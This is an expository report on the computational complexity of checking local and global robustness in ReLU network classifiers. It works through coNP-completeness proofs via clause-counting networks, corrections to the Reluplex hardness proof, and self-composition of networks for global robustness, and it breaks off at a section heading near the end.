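# The computational complexity of global and local robustness in ReLU networks

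## What do local and global robustness ask, and how is the difficulty of checking them measured?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and assigns it to one of several classes. Attackers can often change the assigned class by altering the list so slightly that a person would notice nothing. A classifier is robust where no such alteration exists. It is locally robust at a given input if every input close to it gets the same class, and globally robust if this holds for all inputs at once. For the networks treated below, whether a network is locally or globally robust has an exact yes-or-no answer. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, can describe how hard that answer is to find.

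### ReLU networks, scores and confidence

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass in one direction, from d inputs through s hidden units to the outputs. Each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of the values it receives plus a constant called its bias. The weights and bias are fixed. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the unit then outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise, and the activation pattern is the list of which hidden units are on. For a given activation pattern, each hidden unit outputs either z or zero, so the network is an affine map, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

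All weights and biases are rational numbers, which keeps the arithmetic in a ReLU network exact. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot compute certain sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions precisely, so with these it may be impossible to tell even which of two outputs is larger.

The network outputs one score for each class, written N₁(x), N₂(x) and so on. The class of x is the index of the highest score, or the smallest such index if several classes tie for the highest score. Wurm (2026) adopts this tie-breaking rule in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* so that every input has exactly one class. The confidence at x is the score of the chosen class minus the highest other score. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) use the same margin in *Verification of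 Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when two or more classes tie for the highest score.

The literature also uses "confidence" for a second quantity, softmax confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, which is the probability that the softmax function gives the chosen class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e raised to each score by the sum of all such powers. With two classes, softmax confidence rises and falls with the margin. With three, it can differ even when the margin is the same. For example, the scores (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −10) both have margin 1, but their softmax confidences are about 0.58 and 0.73.

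A very small network will serve as the running example. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

g(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 1/4) + 4·ReLU(x − 3/4)

Up to x = 1/4, both units are off and g(x) = 1. Between 1/4 and 3/4, the first unit is on and g(x) = 2 − 4x. From 3/4 onwards, g(x) = −1. Two units allow four activation patterns, but only three occur here because the second unit is never on without the first. Inputs where g is positive belong to class A and all others to class B, so the boundary is at x = 1/2. In the general scheme, B is class 1 with constant score 0, and A is class 2 with score g(x). The tie at x = 1/2 then goes to B, and the confidence at x is |g(x)|.

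The score g(x) can be negative because the output is affine, with no ReLU applied to it, as in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026). Wurm also applies ReLU to the outputs. This difference doesn't affect the example, because adding 1 to both scores makes them nonnegative without changing any class or confidence.

### One quantifier or two

Fix a perturbation size ε and measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any single coordinate. A network is locally robust at a given input x₀ if

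for all x within ε of x₀: class(x) = class(x₀).

Local robustness has one quantifier, "for all x", and x₀ is given as part of the question. With ε = 0.1 in the example, the neighbourhood of x₀ = 0.3 runs from 0.2 to 0.4. Since g never increases, its lowest value there is g(0.4) = 0.4. This is positive, so the whole neighbourhood is in class A and the network is robust at 0.3. The network is not robust at x₀ = 0.45, because g(0.45) = 0.2 puts that point in class A, while g(0.55) = −0.2 puts 0.55, which is within ε of it, in class B.

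The global version quantifies over the first input too:

for all x and all x′ within ε of each other: class(x′) = class(x).

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that no non-trivial classifier satisfies this condition as literally stated, because inputs near a decision boundary always violate it. To see why (worked here), consider a straight line from an input of one class to an input of another, divided into steps no longer than ε. The class differs between the ends of the line, so it changes during some step, and the two ends of that step violate the condition. In the example, the condition fails at every input from 0.4 up to, but not including, 0.6. Workable definitions therefore demand less. Some require a stable class only where the confidence reaches a chosen level, and others bound how far the scores may move. The exact wording affects the complexity and needs separate treatment, but all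 these definitions keep the two quantifiers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes global robustness among relational specifications, which relate several runs of a network to one another. Athavale and colleagues make the same distinction in program verification terms. They class local robustness as a safety property, which a single bad run can refute, and global robustness as a 2-safety property, which takes a pair of runs to refute.

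### What a local certificate leaves open

Most verification tools check local robustness, and a user can repeat the check for each important input. Each certificate establishes the class of the neighbouring inputs, but not whether those inputs are themselves robust. For example, the certificate at x₀ = 0.3 establishes that 0.4 is in class A, but 0.4 is not robust, because g(0.5) = 0 and a step of 0.1 from 0.4 therefore lands in class B.

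Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give three reasons why collecting more local certificates does not help. The input space usually has too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover in practice. Robustness in the checked neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in the others. Each check also takes a noticeable amount of time. To illustrate the first reason, suppose ε = 0.1, so that each neighbourhood is a box of side 0.2. Covering all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1 then takes 5 boxes in one dimension and 5ᵈ in d dimensions. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 5⁷⁸⁴, a number with 548 digits. Athavale and colleagues call local guarantees valuable but partial, since unsafe behaviour may occur in unexplored regions.

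A drawback of global robustness is that it covers all inputs, including images of pure noise that no camera will ever produce. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen concede that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful inputs that could be used to exclude the noise. A "yes" to the global question is still very useful because it covers the meaningful inputs too. But a "no" is harder to interpret, since the pair of inputs that violates robustness may be meaningful or just noise.

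### What counts as the size of a question

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's written description, which here includes the network, the number ε and, for the local question, the input x₀. Wurm defines the size of a network as T·L, where T is the number of neurons and L is the largest number of bits in any weight or bias. Soltanalian counts neurons plus nonzero coefficients and treats the length of the longest binary number as a separate quantity. T neurons have at most T² connections, so a running time that is polynomial in one measure is also polynomial in the other.

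Because the weights are written in binary, a weight of one million takes only 20 bits. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the weight itself, such as one that steps through the inputs on a grid that gets finer as the weights get larger, therefore takes time exponential in the length of the problem's description.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input size. The obvious method for checking robustness goes through the activation patterns one at a time and solves a system of linear inequalities for each. Each system can be solved in polynomial time, but the method as a whole takes longer than that because the number of patterns doubles with each hidden unit. There are four patterns to try for g, but 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits, for a network with 300 hidden units.

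### The complexity classes

Suppose a host has 100 acquaintances and knows which pairs of them quarrel.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a guest list contains two people who quarrel. With 20 guests, the host has to check at most 190 pairs.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. An example is deciding whether 20 people can be chosen from a group of 100 so that no two of them quarrel. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible lists of 20, but if the answer is yes, a single suitable list proves it, because each pair on the list can be checked.

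coNP is the mirror image, where "no" answers have the short proofs. Does every list of 20 contain a quarrel? One peaceful list refutes the claim. What would prove it, short of going through all the lists, is much less clear. Local robustness has the same shape: one nearby input of another class refutes it.

D^p is the class of problems that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition. One example is deciding whether the largest independent set in a graph, a set of vertices with no two connected, has exactly 20 members. The answer is yes if an independent set of size 20 exists (the NP condition) and none of size 21 does (the coNP condition). Arora and Barak (2007) use this example in *Complexity Theory* and remark that a "yes" does not seem to have a short certificate. Giotis (2004), in notes on a lecture by Paul Beame, gives the same problem for cliques, sets in which every two vertices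 are connected, and writes it as the difference of two NP sets.

FP^NP is a class of functions rather than yes-or-no questions. It contains every function that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute if it can query an NP solver and get instant answers. For example, a host with 100 acquaintances can find the size of the largest peaceful list by asking the solver whether a list of 50 exists, then trying 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and continuing this way for at most seven questions. Wurm observes that a flawless robustness verifier amounts to an oracle for coNP. Flipping its answers gives an oracle for NP, so the verifier could be used as the solver.

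Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions of the form "does something exist such that for all…". One example is whether a club's admission rule, built from "and", "or" and "not", can be shortened without changing who gets in. The answer is yes if a shorter rule exists that agrees with the old one on every possible applicant.

Π₂ᵖ reverses the order to "for all, there exists". For example, the club's rule is as short as it can be if, for every shorter rule, there exists an applicant whom the two rules treat differently. Arora and Barak introduce this level with the same kind of problem, minimising logical formulas, which arises in circuit design. Wurm shows that deciding whether a given ReLU network is the smallest one that computes its function is in Π₂ᵖ, but leaves open whether this is among the hardest problems in that class.

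A problem is among the hardest in a class, or complete for it, if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true, is complete for NP. Deciding whether no assignment makes the formula true is complete for coNP.

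The classes are ordered as follows, with P^NP standing for the yes-or-no counterpart of FP^NP:

P ⊆ NP and coNP ⊆ D^p ⊆ P^NP ⊆ Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ

P lies inside both NP and coNP, and P^NP lies inside both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. Nobody has proved that any of these inclusions is strict. The encyclopedia article *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the conjecture that P differs from NP as often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. The conjecture that NP differs from coNP is stronger, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP. The textbook *Computational Complexity* (2009) gives a still stronger conjecture, that all levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which includes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ, are distinct. If P equals NP, all of these classes equal P. So any claim that one robustness problem is strictly harder than another depends on a conjecture of this kind, unless it has a separate proof.

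### What hardness says about a particular network

Wurm proves that local robustness of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm decides it in polynomial time for every network, input and ε. This result covers the infinite family of instances as a whole and doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to check. For example, a few lines of arithmetic were enough for g. Wurm likewise notes that a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, "may still have easy instances".

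Soltanalian studied whether verification is still hard after a little random noise removes any exact coincidences among a network's weights. In this setting, an adversary picks a network, and independent Gaussian noise then perturbs every weight and bias. If randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all NP problems, which is again unproven, then no verifier that is always correct has an expected running time polynomial in the size for every starting network. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer at a fixed noise level of 2⁻¹¹. The adversary still chooses the starting network, and Soltanalian says that the theorem does not claim typical trained networks are hard and does not predict how long a verifier will run on them. Fast algorithms also remain possible when the input dimension is fixed, when the network is monotone, or when only a few units can switch between on and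 off.

### Quantifiers over real numbers

The proofs in the party and club examples were finite objects (a guest list, a rule, an applicant). The quantifiers in robustness range over real numbers, and any neighbourhood contains infinitely many of them, so it is not obvious that the same classes apply. Wurm shows that they do by using a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985 about statements built from addition, comparison and rational constants. The number of alternating blocks of "exists" and "for all" in such a statement determines its level: one block of "for all" gives coNP, "exists, for all" gives Σ₂ᵖ, and "for all, exists" gives Π₂ᵖ. Such a statement can describe a ReLU network in a length proportional to the network's size, because each unit adds only a few linear conditions.

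The measure of difficulty depends on how many times the quantifiers alternate between "for all" and "there exists", so consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one block. "For all x" and "for all x and all x′" are each one block, so the second quantifier in global robustness does not by itself place the question above coNP.

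## Why is local robustness of a ReLU network coNP-complete?

Local robustness is in coNP because an activation pattern and a wrong class together form a short proof that a network is not robust. The proof that it is also among the hardest problems in coNP uses a small ReLU network that counts the satisfied clauses of a logical formula.

### A short proof of non-robustness

Suppose a network is not robust at x₀, which is in class j. Then some input x within ε of x₀ is in another class k. Finding x is hard only because nobody knows in advance which hidden units are on at x. Given the activation pattern at x and the class k, what remains is a system of linear conditions. The unknowns are the d coordinates of x and the outputs y of the s hidden units, and the conditions are:

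- every coordinate of x is within ε of the same coordinate of x₀;
- for each unit that is on, z ≥ 0 and y = z;
- for each unit that is off, z ≤ 0 and y = 0;
- class k beats class j, which means Nₖ(x) ≥ Nⱼ(x) if k < j, and Nₖ(x) > Nⱼ(x) if k > j.

Each z is a weighted sum of inputs and earlier outputs plus a constant, so every condition is linear. The input x is outside class j as soon as any class scores higher than j, so class k need not have the highest score. Linear programming decides in polynomial time whether all 2d + 2s + 1 conditions can be satisfied together. Wurm uses this certificate to place local robustness in coNP.

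The last condition is a strict inequality, but standard linear programs allow only ≤, ≥ and =. Wurm cites a 1998 result by Jonsson and Bäckström that systems with both strict and non-strict inequalities are still solvable in polynomial time. We can also show this directly (worked here) by adding an unknown t, replacing Nₖ(x) > Nⱼ(x) with Nₖ(x) ≥ Nⱼ(x) + t, and maximising t subject to t ≤ 1. The original system has a solution exactly when the largest possible t is positive.

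In the running example, the network g is not robust at x₀ = 0.45 with ε = 0.1. The centre is in class A and the wrong class is B. For the pattern with the first unit on and the second off, the conditions reduce to

0.35 ≤ x ≤ 0.55, 1/4 ≤ x ≤ 3/4 and 0 ≥ 2 − 4x.

Every x from 0.5 to 0.55 satisfies these conditions, so this pattern and class B together prove non-robustness. At x₀ = 0.55, the centre is in class B and the wrong class is A. Ties go to B, so the last condition becomes 2 − 4x > 0. The largest t is 0.2, at x = 0.45, so the network is not robust at x₀ = 0.55 either.

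Proving that the network is robust at x₀ = 0.3 requires showing that all four systems, one for each pattern, have no solution. With s hidden units there are 2ˢ systems. Many verifiers encode this search as a mixed-integer program, which has an extra 0/1 unknown for each hidden unit to record whether it is on. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this encoding needs a lower and an upper bound on every z, which may not exist if the inputs are unbounded. For local robustness, the neighbourhood of x₀ supplies these bounds.

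### Why the proof contains the pattern and not the input

The activation pattern serves as the proof, rather than the bad input x, because the pattern always takes one bit per hidden unit. Running the network on x would also show the wrong class, but x is a list of real numbers. Some real numbers have no finite description, and a rational number may have too many digits for a polynomial-time algorithm to read.

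The linear program can be used to prove that a short x exists. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Sälzer and Lange use this theorem to derive a polynomial bound on the length of x. So x can serve as the proof, although the argument that it is short enough relies on the pattern.

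*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) avoids this difficulty by assuming that all inputs have the same number of bits, as in most image formats. This makes x short enough to be the certificate itself. The approach also works for the Euclidean distance, whose neighbourhoods are round and so can't be described by Wurm's linear conditions.

The difficulty comes from the number of on/off combinations of the ReLU units, each of which gives a separate linear program. With ten hidden units, there are only 1,024 linear programs to solve, and Sälzer and Lange note that the problem is in P for any fixed limit on the number of ReLU units. If every unit outputs z itself instead of max(0, z), there is only one case to check, and Wurm shows that local robustness is then in P for networks of any size.

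### A network that counts satisfied clauses

To show that local robustness is among the hardest problems in coNP, it is enough to translate one coNP-complete problem into it. The usual choice concerns 3-CNF formulas. A literal is a logical variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and a 3-CNF formula joins clauses with "and":

φ = (a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)

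An assignment of truth values to the variables satisfies φ if every clause contains at least one true literal. Satisfiability is NP-complete even for 3-CNF formulas, so deciding whether a 3-CNF formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete.

Wurm builds a ReLU network M, the CNF network, from any such formula with n variables and m clauses. M has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. An input can also take values such as 0.5 or 17, which stand for neither. The construction must prevent such values from making the output indicate a solution that corresponds to no assignment.

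The first hidden layer has four units for each variable. If xₐ is the input for variable a, they produce the two values

Tₐ = 2·ReLU(xₐ − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(xₐ − 1)

Fₐ = 2·ReLU(1/2 − xₐ) − 2·ReLU(−xₐ)

Tₐ, the value of the literal a, is 0 up to xₐ = 1/2, rises to 1 at xₐ = 1 and stays there. Fₐ, the value of "not a", is 1 up to xₐ = 0, falls to 0 at xₐ = 1/2 and stays there. For any xₐ, at most one of them is positive, and both are 0 at xₐ = 1/2.

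The second hidden layer has two units for each clause. If S is the sum of the clause's three literal values, the two units together give ReLU(S) − ReLU(S − 1), which equals S when S is between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when S is larger. A clause with three true literals therefore counts the same as a clause with one.

The output M(x) is the sum of the m clause values. Besides the n inputs, the network has 4n + 2m + 1 nodes: four for each variable, two for each clause and one for the output. Wurm's extra ReLU on the output does not change this sum, because it is never negative. Building the network takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

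Wurm proves three properties of M.

1. On inputs consisting of 0s and 1s, M counts the satisfied clauses. Each literal value is then 1 if the literal is true and 0 if it is false. So S is at least 1 for a satisfied clause, whose value is 1, and S is 0 for every other clause.

2. No real input does better than its rounding. Round each coordinate to 1 if it is above 1/2 and to 0 otherwise, and take a clause that the rounded input does not satisfy. If the clause contains a, then a is false, so xₐ ≤ 1/2 and Tₐ = 0. If it contains "not a", then a is true, so xₐ > 1/2 and Fₐ = 0. All three literal values are 0, so the clause contributes nothing to M(x). Each remaining clause contributes at most 1, so M(x) is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies.

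3. M is 0 at (1/2, …, 1/2), because all literal values are 0 there.

It follows that the largest value of M over all real inputs is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it is not. For the formula φ above, n = m = 3 and the network has 19 nodes besides the inputs. Its values at four inputs are:

| Input (a, b, c) | Clause values | M | Rounded input | Clauses the rounded input satisfies |
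|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1.6 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |

### From a formula to a local robustness question

The following construction, worked out for this report, turns the CNF network into a local robustness question. Class 1 has the constant score m − 1/2, and class 2 has the score M(x). The centre is x₀ = (1/2, …, 1/2) and ε = 1/2, so the neighbourhood is all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1. Wurm uses the same two scores in a proof about backdoors, and Marro and Lombardi use the same centre and ε with a different network.

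M is 0 at the centre, so the centre is in class 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, M is at most m − 1 everywhere, which is less than m − 1/2, so the whole neighbourhood is in class 1 and the network is robust at the centre. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives an input of 0s and 1s at distance exactly 1/2 from the centre. M equals m at that input, which puts it in class 2, so the network is not robust at the centre. The network is therefore robust at the centre exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and local robustness is coNP-complete.

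For φ, class 1 has score 2.5. The centre gives class 2 a score of 0, but (1, 0, 0) gives it 3, so the centre is not robust. An unsatisfiable formula with two clauses is

(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a).

Here M is 1 up to x = 1/3, falls to 0 at x = 1/2, returns to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. It never reaches the class 1 score of 1.5, so the centre is robust.

A smaller ε does not make the problem easier. For ε = 0.01, replacing each input x by 1/2 + 50(x − 1/2) before it enters M makes the neighbourhood of radius 0.01 cover the same values as before. This only changes the weights and biases of the first layer.

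### The original proof and its corrections

The result goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented a solver for linear arithmetic with ReLU constraints. The paper claimed that a broader problem, reachability, is NP-complete. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether some input that meets given linear conditions produces outputs that meet other linear conditions. Non-robustness is a special case, in which the input must be close to x₀ and a wrong class must get the highest score.

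A companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), describes how the solver tries to avoid checking all 2ˢ patterns. Reluplex first sets the ReLU constraints aside and works on the linear part of the problem. It derives bounds on the units' values from the linear equations, and these bounds often show that a unit can only be on or only be off, so it needs no case split. The solver verified properties of the 45 networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLU units.

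Sälzer and Lange found a gap in each half of the NP-completeness proof, though they see no reason to doubt the result. To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it, but they didn't show that a solvable instance always has a solution of polynomial size. Sälzer and Lange repaired this by guessing the activation pattern instead and then solving the linear program.

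The hardness half had a concrete error. Like the CNF network, the construction has to deal with inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. It sends each input x between 0 and 1 through the test

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

where ε is a small constant unrelated to the perturbation size. The test was supposed to give a value between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that for ε ≤ 1/2 every x between 0 and 1 gives such a value, so the test excludes nothing. With ε = 0.1, for example, x = 0.2 gives 0.

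The effect on the proof is that the construction would declare every formula satisfiable. The following example is worked out here from the construction as Sälzer and Lange reproduce it. In that network, a positive literal has value x, a negated one has value 1 − x, and a clause counts as satisfied if its three values add up to at least 1. If every input is 1/2, then every literal has value 1/2 and every clause has sum 3/2, so all clauses count as satisfied, whatever the formula is. The test also accepts these inputs. The CNF network outputs 0 on the same input.

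Sälzer and Lange replaced the test by

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, and required its output to be exactly 0. They report that Katz and colleagues had also repaired the hardness half in an extended version of their article, but had left the gap in the membership half.

Local robustness is a special case of reachability, so it could be easier even though reachability is hard. The repaired proof for reachability requires several outputs to have exact values, whereas a robustness question only compares scores. For inputs of fixed precision, Marro and Lombardi prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an untargeted attack exists, meaning an input within ε of x₀ in any other class. A network is locally robust at x₀ exactly when no such attack exists, so deciding local robustness is coNP-complete. The network in their proof uses two ReLU units to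 convert each input to true or false with a step from 0 to 1. The step is exact only because its sloping part fits between two neighbouring fixed-precision values.

Wurm proved coNP-completeness for arbitrary real inputs in 2024 through a chain of reductions from a global question about score changes, to whether two networks compute the same function, and then to local robustness. The shorter proof above uses the CNF network from 2026.

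### One hidden layer is enough

The CNF network has two hidden layers, but Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability is NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. Their network has 2n + m hidden units and computes

h(x) = (sum over the variables of |xᵢ − 1/2|) − (sum over the clauses of ReLU(1 − L)).

L is the sum of the clause's three literal values, where a positive literal has value xᵢ and a negated one has value 1 − xᵢ. Two ReLU units compute each |xᵢ − 1/2|. For coordinates between 0 and 1, the sum over the variables is at most n/2, with equality only if every coordinate is 0 or 1. In that case, the sum over the clauses is 0 exactly when all clauses are satisfied. So h can reach n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

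This network also gives a local robustness question (worked here). Assume that each clause contains three different variables, a restriction under which satisfiability is still NP-complete. Let eᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to its rounded value, so that |xᵢ − 1/2| = 1/2 − eᵢ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the rounded input leaves some clause unsatisfied. Each false literal in that clause has value eᵢ, so L is the sum of three of the eᵢ, and

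h(x) ≤ n/2 − (sum of all eᵢ) − (1 − L) ≤ n/2 − 1.

Now let class 1 have the constant score n/2 − 1/2 and class 2 the score h(x), again with centre (1/2, …, 1/2) and ε = 1/2. Since h is 0 at the centre, the centre is in class 1, and it is robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For φ, this construction uses nine hidden units instead of 18. The drawback is that h grows without limit outside the neighbourhood, whereas M never exceeds m on any real input.

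Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, although Sälzer and Lange had already proved hardness for inputs between 0 and 1. Their result still goes further in one respect, because it holds for any threshold and any set of inputs that contains an open set, however small. They show that it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays at or below the threshold on the whole set.

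Their proof starts from graphs whose edges have positive or negative integer weights. The question is whether the vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have positive total weight, which is NP-complete. The network has one input per vertex and computes

f(x) = sum over the edges of (weight of the edge) × |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where i and j are the ends of the edge. If the vertices in one group get input 1 and the others 0, f(x) is the total weight between the groups. For other inputs, imagine a threshold rising from the smallest coordinate to the largest. At each moment it splits the vertices into those above it and those below. f(x) adds up the weights of these splits, each multiplied by the distance over which the threshold produces it. If f(x) is positive, at least one split must therefore have positive weight.

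In a triangle with weight 2 between vertices 1 and 2, −1 between 2 and 3, and −3 between 1 and 3, the cut separating vertex 2 from the others has weight 2 − 1 = 1, so f(0, 1, 0) = 1. Since the network has no biases, shrinking the input shrinks the output in proportion, so f(0, 0.001, 0) = 0.001. Therefore, if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin.

In a local version worked out for this report, class 1 has the constant score 0, class 2 has the score f(x), and the centre is the origin, where the tie goes to class 1. If no split has positive weight, the origin is robust for every ε. Otherwise it is robust for no positive ε, so even a very rough approximation of the largest safe ε would reveal whether a split with positive weight exists. The origin has confidence 0 in this construction, whereas the centre of the question built from h has confidence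 (n − 1)/2. The published version, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025), adds that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum of a ReLU network's output to within a constant factor, again assuming P ≠ NP.

Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability is still NP-hard even if all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. However, the networks in all these proofs need more inputs as the formula or graph grows, so the proofs do not show hardness for a fixed number of input dimensions.

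## How do two copies of a network turn the global question into a local one?

A local verifier searches for one bad input, whereas a violation of global robustness is a pair of inputs. Running two copies of the network side by side as one network combines the pair into one longer input and turns a disagreement between the copies into a property of a single output. Program verifiers already used this construction, known as self-composition, to check whether software leaks secrets.

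### A violation is a pair of runs

Global robustness is a 2-safety property, so no single run of the example network g can refute it. The network puts 0.45 in class A and 0.55 in class B. Each result is acceptable on its own, but together they violate global robustness for ε = 0.1. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives this as the reason for treating global specifications as hyperproperties.

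The term comes from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). A hyperproperty is a property of the whole set of a system's runs. It is a k-safety property if, whenever it fails, some set of at most k runs is enough to show the failure. Some hyperproperties are not k-safety for any k. One example is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be below one second. A few slow runs are not enough to show that it fails, because many fast runs may outweigh them.

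The standard 2-safety example in security is noninterference, which requires that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. Suppose a program prints 1 if a secret PIN is even and 0 if it is odd. The run on 1234 prints 1, but showing that the output depends on the PIN takes a second run, such as the one on 1235, which prints 0. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, combine the program with a renamed copy of itself, give both copies the same public inputs but possibly different secrets, and check whether their public outputs agree. Terauchi and Aiken (2005), in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem*, credit them with the name "self-composition" and describe the method as a simple program transformation that reduces the problem to an ordinary safety problem.

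*Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) notes that self-composition is sound and complete for k-safety, but that the extra copies greatly enlarge the state space to search. The order in which the copies step also affects how hard the combined program is to verify. A feed-forward network has no loops, so its two copies can advance together, layer by layer.

### The doubled network

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define the self-composition of a network N as the function that takes the pair (x, x′) to the pair (N(x), N(x′)). To build it, replace each weight matrix W by the block-diagonal matrix

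W 0
0 W

and write each list of biases twice. The doubled network has 2d inputs and 2s hidden units, and no connection runs between the copies. The number of nonzero weights doubles too, but no weight needs more digits than before.

For g, the four hidden units compute ReLU(x − 1/4), ReLU(x − 3/4), ReLU(x′ − 1/4) and ReLU(x′ − 3/4). The first two give g(x) and the last two give g(x′).

### From a band to a box

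The relevant inputs to the combined network are the pairs (x, x′) with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i. These are 2d linear conditions, so a reachability solver can use them directly. A local robustness query allows only a box of inputs with equal sides around one centre. For a network with one input between 0 and 1, the pairs (x, x′) fill a unit square, and the pairs with |x − x′| ≤ ε form a diagonal band from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With ε = 0.1, the band covers 19% of the square. The smallest box around the band is the whole square, which also contains irrelevant pairs such as (0, 1).

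Boetius and Leue avoid the band by changing variables. Instead of x and x′, the inputs are x and a perturbation η, with each coordinate of η between −ε and ε. These ranges are independent of each other, so together they form a box. The network then computes x′ itself, as x + η clipped to the input domain. For inputs between 0 and 1, the clipping takes two ReLU units per coordinate, arranged like those that cap the clause values in the CNF network:

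clip(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)

For negative t, this equals 0. Clipping never moves x′ further from x, because x is in the domain. Conversely, every pair in the band arises from η = x′ − x, so the box produces exactly the pairs in the band.

The sides of the box still differ, since each coordinate of x has range 1 and each coordinate of η has range 2ε. Writing η = 2ε(v − 1/2), with each coordinate of v between 0 and 1, makes them equal. The inputs (x, v) now fill the unit cube in 2d dimensions, which is the neighbourhood of radius 1/2 around the point (1/2, …, 1/2). At this centre η is 0, so both copies receive the same input and give the same output.

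### One output for "the classes differ"

The simplest way to compare the copies is to check, for each pair of classes j and k, whether x can be in class j while x′ is in class k. Swapping x and x′ turns a violation for (j, k) into one for (k, j), so each unordered pair needs only one query, which makes 45 queries for ten classes.

A single query is also possible, because ReLU units can compute maxima and minima:

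max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

A minimum is nonnegative when all its arguments are, so it works as "and", while a maximum works as "or". Boetius and Leue use this to build an output that is nonnegative exactly when some class has the highest score in both copies. They note that this treats ties loosely. In the example, A and B tie at 0.5, so the pair (0.45, 0.5) counts as agreeing, even though the tie-breaking rule used here puts 0.45 in A and 0.5 in B.

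Ties can be handled exactly (worked here). An input is in class j if Nⱼ is strictly greater than every score with a smaller index and at least as large as every score with a larger index. Replace each strict condition a > 0 by a ≥ t₀, for a small positive t₀. Let Cⱼ(x) be the minimum of the resulting differences, so that Cⱼ(x) ≥ 0 guarantees that x is in class j. Then define

V(x, x′) = the maximum, over all j ≠ k, of min(Cⱼ(x), Cₖ(x′)).

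If V ≥ 0, the classes differ. The converse can fail for a pair whose scores are almost tied, but if t₀ is small enough and any violating pair exists, one with V ≥ 0 exists. A suitable t₀ needs only polynomially many digits. For fixed activation patterns of both copies and fixed classes j and k, the largest margin t by which all the strict conditions can hold is the optimal value of a linear program, as in the local case. If this margin is positive, it is at least 2⁻ᵖ, where p is a polynomial in the size of the question, so one choice of t₀ works for all patterns.

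The doubled network has two classes. Class 1, "violation", has score V, and class 2, "no violation", has score 0. Ties go to class 1, so an input is in class 1 exactly when V ≥ 0. At the centre, x = x′ and V is negative because Cⱼ(x) ≥ 0 and Cₖ(x) ≥ 0 cannot both hold, so the centre is in class 2. The original network is globally robust exactly when the doubled network is locally robust at its centre. A definition that includes a confidence level only adds a condition to the minimum.

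### The query for g

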